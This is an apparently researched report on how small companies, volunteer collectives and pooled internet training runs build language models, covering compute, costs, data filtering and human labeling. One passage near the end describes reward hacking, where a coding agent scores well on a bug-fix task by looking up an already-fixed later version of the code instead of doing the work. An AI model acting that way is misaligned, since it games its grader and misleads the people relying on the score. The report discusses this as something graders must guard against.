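Nemotron also shows that a low score in bits per byte doesn't guarantee a strong finished model. Its base model predicted mathematical solutions better than DeepSeek's, but the finished Nemotron solved only 27% of 400 private competition problems, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 65%. Magic suspects Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

Magic tested its own models on the same problems after a short period of reinforcement learning. The $0.5 million model solved 31%, less than half of V4-Pro's score, although its base model had predicted solutions better than V4-Pro's. The $4 million model solved 72%, more than V4-Pro and slightly less than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which solved 75%. But Claude 5.1 solved 98%, and GPT-6 Astra solved all of them.

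This comparison is unfair to Magic because the other companies had presumably used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, and Magic's scores were still rising. It also favors Magic, which had trained its models specifically on mathematics. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well the models would handle long agentic tasks, and Magic lists reinforcement learning for those tasks among its next projects. In September it had an excellent base model but no product that could compete with Claude or GPT.

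The $0.5 million also excludes the cost of finding the recipe. Magic's search began in late 2024, when its attempts to scale up a small model kept failing in different ways. To judge a proposed change, the researchers trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept the change if the trend suggested it would help at full size. Every few weeks they trained a model at a tenth of full size, and every few months they did a full run. One full run, V3 (unrelated to DeepSeek-V3), used 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 24 times as much as the $0.5 million run.

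The five largest runs that Magic lists add up to 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 85% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. At the prices Magic gives for its latest models, those runs would have cost at least $20 million, not counting smaller experiments and salaries. Progress was also very uneven. In July 2026 Magic's recipe was about as efficient as the one for Moonshot's year-old Kimi K2, and two months later it was more than 20 times as efficient. Magic has described its working method but not the recipe, so another team with $0.5 million can't simply repeat the run.

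Magic says that it is "likely the smallest team in the world training trillion parameter models", but doesn't say how small. In August 2024 it announced that it had 23 employees, 8,000 H100 chips and $465 million in total funding. Even if its staff has since doubled or tripled, it would still be much smaller than DeepSeek's. But few groups of 23 people have the money to spend two years on research with thousands of chips and nothing to sell.

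### Chinese companies with a few hundred people

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu are closer to DeepSeek in size. Moonshot is privately owned and publishes little about itself, but press reports around the end of 2025 put its staff at about 300. MiniMax and Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose more. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025 and spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, according to its prospectus. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had nearly 900 employees in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them in research and development. It spent 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research and development in 2024, roughly 70% of it on computing. Zhipu is too large to count as a small team, and its investors include local governments.

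Not all of this spending went into language models, because both companies also make other products, such as MiniMax's video generator. Still, their annual research budgets were around 10 to 15 times what Arcee spent on its whole family of models.

The extra money has paid for models that are generally stronger than Arcee's but still behind the leaders. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared the best open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with the best closed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the top three open-weight models scored 34% to 36%, while GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45%. The gap between the open-weight models and GPT-5.5 was wider on research-level physics (4% to 12% against 27%) and on hard coding tasks in a command-line terminal (43% to 46% against 61%).

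Zhipu's results vary by subject. Its GLM-5.3 is only six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index, but it solved just 45% of Magic's mathematics problems. There is less recent evidence on MiniMax. In DatologyAI's figures, MiniMax's M2.7 scored below Trinity-Large-Thinking on two agent tests and one mathematics test, but those are the tests on which Trinity did best.

### Size, money and distance from the frontier

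The table includes DeepSeek for comparison. Its last column mixes different tests and dates, so it can support only a rough ranking.

| Company | Staff | Compute of final pretraining run | Cost | Capital raised | Distance from the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee (Trinity Large) | about 30, plus 37 credited partner staff | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $20 million for four models | just under $50 million before September 2026 | about 15 months on science questions; close on some agent tests |
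| Magic (largest V5 model) | 23 in 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about $4 million for the run | $465 million by August 2024 | no finished model; 72% against 100% in mathematics |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | about 300 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 | not published | more than $1 billion | about 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam for K2.6 |
| MiniMax (M2.7) | 385 | not published | $189 million for all research in 2024 | about $620 million from its listing alone | no comparable estimate |
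| Zhipu (GLM-5.3) | nearly 900 | not published | about $300 million for all research in 2024 | about $560 million from its listing alone | 6 to 7 months on cyber tests |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 270 researchers and engineers | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about $16 million in estimated rent | $7.4 billion, after V4's release | 3 to 6 months on reasoning, by its own estimate |

None of these companies has taken the overall lead. Those with hundreds of employees and hundreds of millions of dollars have mostly stayed within about half a year of the leader in their stronger subjects. Arcee, with a tenth of the people and less than a tenth of the money, was further behind. Six companies are too few to separate the effects of staff and money, since companies with more staff usually had more money too. Magic is the exception, with very few people and a lot of capital, and it may have the best pretraining recipe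 of the six.

The small teams have done better at pretraining than at post-training. Arcee's base model reached its target, but the first finished version was weak because little cluster time was left. Magic's base models outperformed DeepSeek's before the company had done much reinforcement learning. The leading labs continue post-training for months, with more tasks and compute than a team of 30 can easily assemble.

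The table probably makes small teams look more successful than they are, because it includes only companies that had something to announce. Arcee came close to being left out, because if its six simultaneous changes had failed, it would have used up its cluster time and most of its cash, and few outsiders would have heard of Trinity Large. Magic would have looked like a failure as recently as early 2026, when its recipe was about a fifth as efficient as Kimi K2's despite all the money it had raised. Other start-ups may have given up at the same stage, sold themselves to a larger company, or gone back to adapting other people's models.

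Some successes could also be missing, since a trading firm that trains a good model for its own use has no reason to publicize it. But failures are easier to overlook, and nobody has a count of the attempts. As a purely hypothetical example, if one in four attempts succeeded, a result like Arcee's would cost an average of $80 million counting failed attempts, rather than $20 million.

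## What have volunteer and open-source collectives managed to train?

Unlike Arcee and Magic, volunteer and open-source collectives have often lacked paid staff, chips they rent or own, or both. Several have still trained working language models from scratch, but none has come close to the frontier. Their models have mostly performed like company models at least two years older, and the gap has not narrowed since 2022. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest model that a group has finished training on scattered, pooled machines. Training it took about a twentieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out a month later.

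### Borrowed clusters

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server where volunteers set out to make a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by members of the group, reports that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

The group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 authors. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied 96 Nvidia A100 chips, and the team trained the 20-billion-parameter model on about 470 billion tokens. That took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The run lasted 1,830 hours, or 176,000 GPU-hours, and testing and evaluation took half as much again. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting the chips for the run alone would have cost about $350,000.

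GPT-NeoX was the largest model of its type that anyone could download, but only the 13th largest overall. The largest had more than 500 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX answered 26% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, while GPT-3, which was almost two years old by then, answered 41%. GPT-3 also did better on most other language tests.

BigScience was a far bigger collaboration, in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated more than a thousand researchers. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. France provided 384 A100s on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, for about three and a half months, under a grant worth some €3 million. Training BLOOM took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about seven times as much as GPT-NeoX. In English, BLOOM was roughly as good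 as the original GPT-3.

Most of BLOOM's thousand participants worked on data, evaluation, law and ethics, often for a few hours a week. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training run, and engineers from Microsoft and Nvidia helped with the software. The core training team was therefore salaried and about as small as EleutherAI's.

### How training works on scattered machines

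Both of these models were trained on ordinary clusters, where fast cables let the chips combine their results at every training step. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

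Pooled training gets around this by exchanging less data, less often. In the most common method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately for a while on its own share of the data. It then works out how far its parameters have moved and sends a compressed version of that change to the others. Every site combines the changes in the same way:

θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ Δ_r

θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, R for the number of sites, and α for a step size. Δ_r is the compressed difference between θ and the parameters that site r reached. If α is 1 and the compression loses nothing, the new model is the average of all the sites' models.

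When training Covenant-72B, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) cut the data exchanged between sites more than 4,000-fold. They divided the changes to the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 numbers, and each site sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This averaged 0.22 bits per parameter, compared with 32 bits at normal precision, about 146 times as much. The sites also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps. Each site stored what it had not sent and added it to the next round, so small changes in a consistent direction added up and were eventually sent.

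A consumer graphics card doesn't have enough memory to hold a large model, so the company Pluralis Research splits the model itself, giving each machine a few layers. The machines have to pass intermediate results back and forth continually, so those results need heavy compression too.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately. Prime Intellect, Arcee's cluster supplier, took this approach with its 2025 model INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts while a smaller group updated the model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. But the project started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the participants did not have to pretrain anything.

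### The largest pooled runs

Prime Intellect's first model, INTELLECT-1, was an early test of pooled pretraining at a useful size. Released in November 2024, it has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 sites took part at once, each with eight H100 chips, and the technical report lists 12 authors. Training used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-NeoX had used almost three years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained with similar compute around the same time. That comparison suggests pooling did not waste much compute, but INTELLECT-1 was still behind the frontier, where OpenAI was already testing o1.

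Nous Research, an American start-up, then trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with a selected group of participants. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would get 25%. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous treats the run as proof that training at this scale works over the internet. The company then began training several new models in parallel, aiming for quality.

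Covenant-72B was much better. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the most for any pooled pretraining run, according to Lidin and colleagues. However, Epoch AI's range for earlier runs goes up to 6 × 10²³, so Consilience may have used a similar amount. Their report has nine authors. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a blockchain network called Bittensor rewarded participants for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 at a time. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, so a typical round used about 135 data center chips worth several million dollars.

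Because strangers could take part, software tested a sample of the submitted changes to see whether they reduced the model's error on a small batch of text. It also compared how much a change improved the model on the participant's assigned data and on other data, which helped catch people who copied someone else's update. On average, 24 participants submitted changes each round, and the system used changes from 17 of them.

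Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023. It scored 67% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Llama 2, but Llama 2 did better on tests of common sense. Covenant-72B was trained on a little over half as many tokens. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, judged in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was old-fashioned by 2026.

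The most recent large experiment relied mainly on consumer hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 machines joining and leaving. This took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of what GPT-NeoX used four years earlier. In April 2026, the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz reported in a blog post, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), that the network behind Covenant had survived a governance crisis and was preparing to train a trillion-parameter model. No finished model seems to have followed.

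### What pooling costs

Pooling wastes some compute because sites have to wait for one another. Covenant's sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so they were training about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's sites were training 82% of the time, even though they exchanged changes less often and their model was much smaller.

The model also learns less from each step when sites train separately. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. That trend suggests 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster, though nobody has tested pooling near that scale. The Pluralis run, with its mixture of home computers, was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s.

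These losses are too small to explain why pooled models are so far behind. They are behind because the volunteers and companies involved have few chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. But from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew only 8-fold in 16 months, or about 5-fold a year. At that rate the gap would never close, though this compares only two runs.

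Volunteers have assembled much more computing power before. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, could have supplied 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about twice what V4-Pro's pretraining took. Epoch AI thinks pooled projects could grow a great deal but are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade. Even so, they complicate regulation. Clark pointed out in *Import AI 398* that many proposals for controlling AI assume authorities can watch large data centers.

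Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next and strongest model. Its *INTELLECT-3* announcement, from November 2025, describes a mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters. The company further trained a base model from Zhipu instead of pretraining its own. Prime Intellect also no longer resembles a volunteer collective. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says the company has more than 6,000 customers.

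### Public money and paid staff

Some open projects have salaried researchers and dependable access to a cluster. Ai2, the nonprofit behind Tülu 3, also trains its own OLMo models and publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The paper on the second generation, OLMo 2, has about 40 authors. The largest OLMo 2 model, released in March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In Ai2's tests it slightly outperformed GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Ai2 started with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models.

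In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. About a hundred people are credited as authors. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips in a public supercomputer. The base model scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then 14 months old, on tests of general knowledge.

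| Model | People | Source of compute | Parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute | Roughly comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) | 17 authors | 96 chips from CoreWeave | 20 billion | 0.47 trillion | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | somewhat below GPT-3 (2020) |
| BLOOM (July 2022) | over 1,000 participants | French public supercomputer | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 (2020) |
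| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | 12 authors | up to 14 pooled sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B (2024) |
| Consilience (2025) | not published | selected pooled sites | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | near chance on MMLU |
| OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | about 40 authors | Ai2's cluster at Google Cloud | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4o mini (2024) |
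| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | about 100 authors | Swiss public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 9 authors, at least 70 participants | about 17 pooled sites at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Llama 2 70B (2023) |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | not published | 330 machines, mostly consumer | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | no comparable estimate |

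### More than a shortage of chips

Donated compute limited both the size of the early models and how much a team could test. EleutherAI could not try different training settings at full size, so it estimated them from the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Black and colleagues concede that these were almost certainly not the best settings for their model. They also trained on data that contained duplicates, partly because they lacked the resources to test at scale whether removing them would help. A programming error slightly changed the architecture, and the team noticed it too late to restart training, though small experiments later suggested that it was harmless.

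The evaluation was also incomplete. The team had made many design choices with code in mind, but it underestimated how difficult and expensive the coding benchmarks would be to run and released the model without running them. It also skipped some comparisons with GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for access.

Relying on volunteers makes this kind of work harder to finish. Phang and colleagues write that people who were enthusiastic at first would gradually do less, deliver late or not deliver at all. High-profile projects had attracted enough motivated people to make up for this, but EleutherAI needed a better way to reward good work in the long run. In 2023 it became a nonprofit with paid staff.

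The retrospective does not mention members leaving for paid jobs, but some did. Sid Black, the lead developer of GPT-NeoX, and Connor Leahy, another of its authors, founded the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. Leo Gao went to OpenAI. Others kept working on open models, including Quentin Anthony, an author of both GPT-NeoX and Covenant-72B. We can't tell from a handful of departures how much difference they made, but losing the lead developer would matter to a core team of 17.

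Apertus is the best evidence that chips and salaries are not enough. It used almost twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, yet it came out nine months later and was weaker. Part of the reason is that Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, about twice as many as V3 uses. The Swiss team also left out data from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, which a less scrupulous developer would have kept. By contrast, the base model that Magic trained for half a million dollars took only a third of Covenant-72B's compute. With a recipe as good as Magic's, the Covenant participants might have matched V4-Pro's base model at predicting text, but such a recipe may not work across scattered machines.

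A better recipe would therefore help these projects at least as much as more chips for the final run. But Magic needed nearly two years of experiments on a large cluster to find one. A collective that gets a cluster for three months, or has volunteers who come and go, would find it very hard to do the same.

### What a covert team would lose by working in private

Open projects attract some of their workforce by being visible. According to Phang and colleagues, researchers with similar problems would join EleutherAI's discussions and offer advice, including on methods that had failed. Some newcomers with no research experience were leading projects within weeks. Anyone could inspect the code and point out mistakes. Outsiders could also publish the group's ideas first, but EleutherAI thought the benefits of openness outweighed that risk.

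BigScience was less open and held its discussions in an invitation-only workspace, which shows that a large group can coordinate without letting everybody watch. But its members knew they were building a public model that they could put on their CVs, and France could justify its grant because the model would be public. A covert team could not advertise for volunteers, accept publicly donated compute or ask strangers why its training run was failing. It would also have to pay people enough to give up public credit. EleutherAI's 17 authors had help from many more people, so their results are a poor guide to what 17 people could do in secret.

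The same openness makes the results available to a covert team, because anyone can download them without telling their makers how they will be used. EleutherAI released its training code and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps of GPT-NeoX. BigScience published a running log of what went wrong while BLOOM was training and how the engineers fixed it. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3's training software, datasets and reinforcement learning environments. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, October 2026) presents new software that Ai2 designed for training mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters.

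The strongest open-weight models come with less information about how they were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of them only about four months behind the leading closed models, but none of the 16 notable releases it examined included the full data recipe. A covert team could copy a complete, well-documented method for training a model that is a year or more out of date. To build a stronger model, it would have to work out the missing parts itself or start from someone else's trained parameters.

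## How much data work and human labeling does a frontier model need?

A team that trains its own model has to find text for pretraining, human examples and judgments for post-training, and tasks that software can score for reinforcement learning. A few engineers can prepare the text, much of which is free. AI models now do a lot of the labeling that used to take dozens or hundreds of people. The leading labs still pay tens of thousands of specialists, largely to write tasks and scoring rules for work that software can't easily check.

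### Turning a web crawl into training text

Many public datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of eight at Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots of the archive into 15 trillion tokens of English text, about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The team first extracted the text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies a text version, but it contains a lot of menus and other clutter, and test models learned more from text that the team extracted with better software. The team then filtered out adult sites, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and pages with signs of low quality, such as heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

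The next job was to remove duplicates. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so the software gives each page 112 numerical fingerprints, computed from its five-word sequences and arranged in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group match. The chance of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Here s is the overlap between the pages, which is the number of different five-word sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either page. Pages with 75% overlap have a 77% chance of matching, and pages with 50% overlap have a 5% chance.

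The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together. This cut the data to 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the test models. It deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in one from 2013 that the team examined, the remaining text was worse than the deleted text. Presumably, good pages had stayed online and reappeared in later snapshots, while much of the junk had not. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better results.

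To find more filters, the team compared more than 50 statistics for the better and worse versions of the 2013 text. It tested 16 candidate filters and kept three, including one that drops pages where no more than 12% of lines end with punctuation. These three and some filters from an older dataset reduced the 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which is about 42% of the tokens that had passed the first round of filtering.

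The team based these decisions on more than 70 test models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained two models on each version of the data, using different random samples, to avoid mistaking luck for improvement. The tests took about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of what DeepSeek reported for V3, and would cost $160,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This work needs a few people who can design good experiments and a modest amount of hardware.

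Developers then mix web text with code, mathematics and other sources, and decide when in training to use each. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues divided a mix of 20 trillion tokens into successive phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, and trained on a 17-trillion-token sample with the same proportions. The best mix is much harder to find publicly than the raw text, because companies treat it as a trade secret.

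### What is free and what the labs keep

Anyone can download FineWeb, the code that produced it and the test models. At roughly four bytes per token, the text would take up around 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper about searching training data, cites a successor, FineWeb2, which adapts the pipeline to other languages. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for reinforcement learning environments.

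Free preference data exists too. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat model in 2023, it listed seven public collections totaling 1.5 million comparisons between responses. About two-thirds of the comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The collections varied in quality.

The leading labs have several data sources that outsiders lack. OpenAI and Anthropic crawl the web themselves. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. With so many users, OpenAI can collect a huge number of judgments this way. Google can see how people work in its documents and spreadsheets, although Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed its use of that knowledge (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). They also believe demand for private code is high enough for buyers to acquire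 failed start-ups just to get it.

A covert team would have no customers to learn from, and it could hardly bid openly for other companies' code.

### From 40 contractors to an industry

Human labeling for language models began on a small scale. Fifty-six contractors supplied the data for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, and five of them produced about half of it, according to *WebGPT* (2021). OpenAI then hired about 40 people through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions and led to ChatGPT.

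*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes how human labelers helped produce two datasets. For the first, they wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts. For the second, they ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, and the whole dataset yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million.

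OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. Training minimizes this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response. If the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores toward the person's preference. A trained reward model can score any number of new responses, so 40 people's judgments can guide far more training than those people could supervise directly.

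Meta used many more labels for the Llama 2 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 written examples, collected through outside vendors. Meta started with millions of examples from other sources, but the model improved when Meta replaced them with fewer, better ones. Meta also needed new comparisons every week, because a reward model trained on responses from older versions of the chat model became less accurate as the chat model changed.

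Meta doesn't say how long the comparisons took. Annotators wrote their own prompts, and conversations averaged about four turns, so 10 minutes per comparison is a reasonable guess. That comes to 236,000 hours, or about 118 people working full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, also a guess, the comparisons would have cost about $4.7 million.

The industry that grew out of this work has changed quickly. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion. After Meta largely absorbed the company, several other labs stopped using it so that Meta couldn't see what data they wanted. Surge AI, a rival, was making close to $1 billion a year by January 2026, according to the same analysis. Investors have kept funding suppliers' growth. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*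 (Deutscher, 2026).

The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI. Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that by November the company had more than five million experts in its network and had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

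Far fewer people work for Mercor at any one time. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, so most of them must be working short hours or earning much less than the widely reported rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. But for law, medicine and finance, the typical advertised rate in early December ranged from $300 at Surge to $24 at another platform, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

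Each lab's total spending on human-made data is less certain. A Time investigation put it at about $1 billion a year for each major lab, according to *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post. Mercor's revenue makes that figure plausible, though it would still be far less than Anthropic spends on compute.

### Where software has replaced the labelers

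R1-Zero, an experimental model from DeepSeek, is the clearest case of a model learning a valuable skill, reasoning, without human examples of it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards came from simple rules, which checked whether the final answer was correct, the code ran correctly, and the reasoning was in the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem.

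R1-Zero still relied on problems and correct answers written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further training on other kinds of writing, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

AI models can also supply preference labels. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators and language models each judged 300 pairs of responses. Two people agreed nearly 80% of the time. People and models agreed about as often, and in one case 90% of the time. *TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. That seems fair for ordinary prompts, but the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so they may share biases that adding more models wouldn't correct. Meta had already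 moved in this direction with Llama 3. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, quotes the company as saying that "most of our training data is model-generated".

Models can also sort pretraining text. To make FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A person spending a minute on each page would have needed about four years of full-time work. The team trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and ran it on all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours, keeping 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on a set of science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text. The classifier also removed a disproportionate amount of text about business, law and entertainment, so the choice of scoring criteria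 affected what the model could learn.

Models now write training text as well. Of the more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that DatologyAI made for Arcee, about 6.5 trillion were web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were code. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token mix once, about 40% of the text Trinity Large was trained on, or nearly 7 trillion tokens, was synthetic.

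Developers can rewrite web pages instead of training a model on the same pages repeatedly. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes the method Arcee's supplier built on, tested this by training small models on 10 billion tokens of real web text plus 10 billion tokens of rewritten versions. It trained the comparison model on the original 10 billion tokens twice. Both approaches used the same source material, so the experiment measured the value of better or more varied wording. Rewriting can make a fixed supply of human text more useful for training, but developers still need that text.

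All these methods need a capable model to do the labeling or writing, so they are more useful for catching up with the best existing models than for surpassing them.

### Why the labs still pay people

Software engineering was the first practical job in which models could learn by trial and error at scale, because tests show whether code works. Engineers can also automate the creation of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software. A language model worked out how to install each program, and software kept a task only if a test failed before the change and passed after it, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the candidates. Other projects get more tasks by having a model insert bugs into working programs. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share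 code.

There is no equivalent test for a good financial analysis or advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about data workers, explains that AI companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of what good work must contain. A language model can then grade new attempts against the rubric. Some companies are trying to get models to write the rubrics too, but Kourabi and Patel found in January that people still wrote most of them.

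Labs also buy simulated software for agents to practice in. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter and were told that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, according to Kourabi and Patel.

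Part of the price covers getting the difficulty right. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 73% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts, and a 92% chance in 128.

The grader must also resist reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and a researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models. The large data companies charge for supplying people quickly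 and supervising them.

Bad tasks waste compute as well as money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a lab reuses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on compute for that task. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has a financial interest in a high estimate. The estimate also assumes long agentic attempts, priced at roughly retail rates. By comparison, all the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1 cost less than $300,000. Still, the argument explains why a lab with a large compute budget will pay well for tasks, and why a small team with less compute needs fewer of them.

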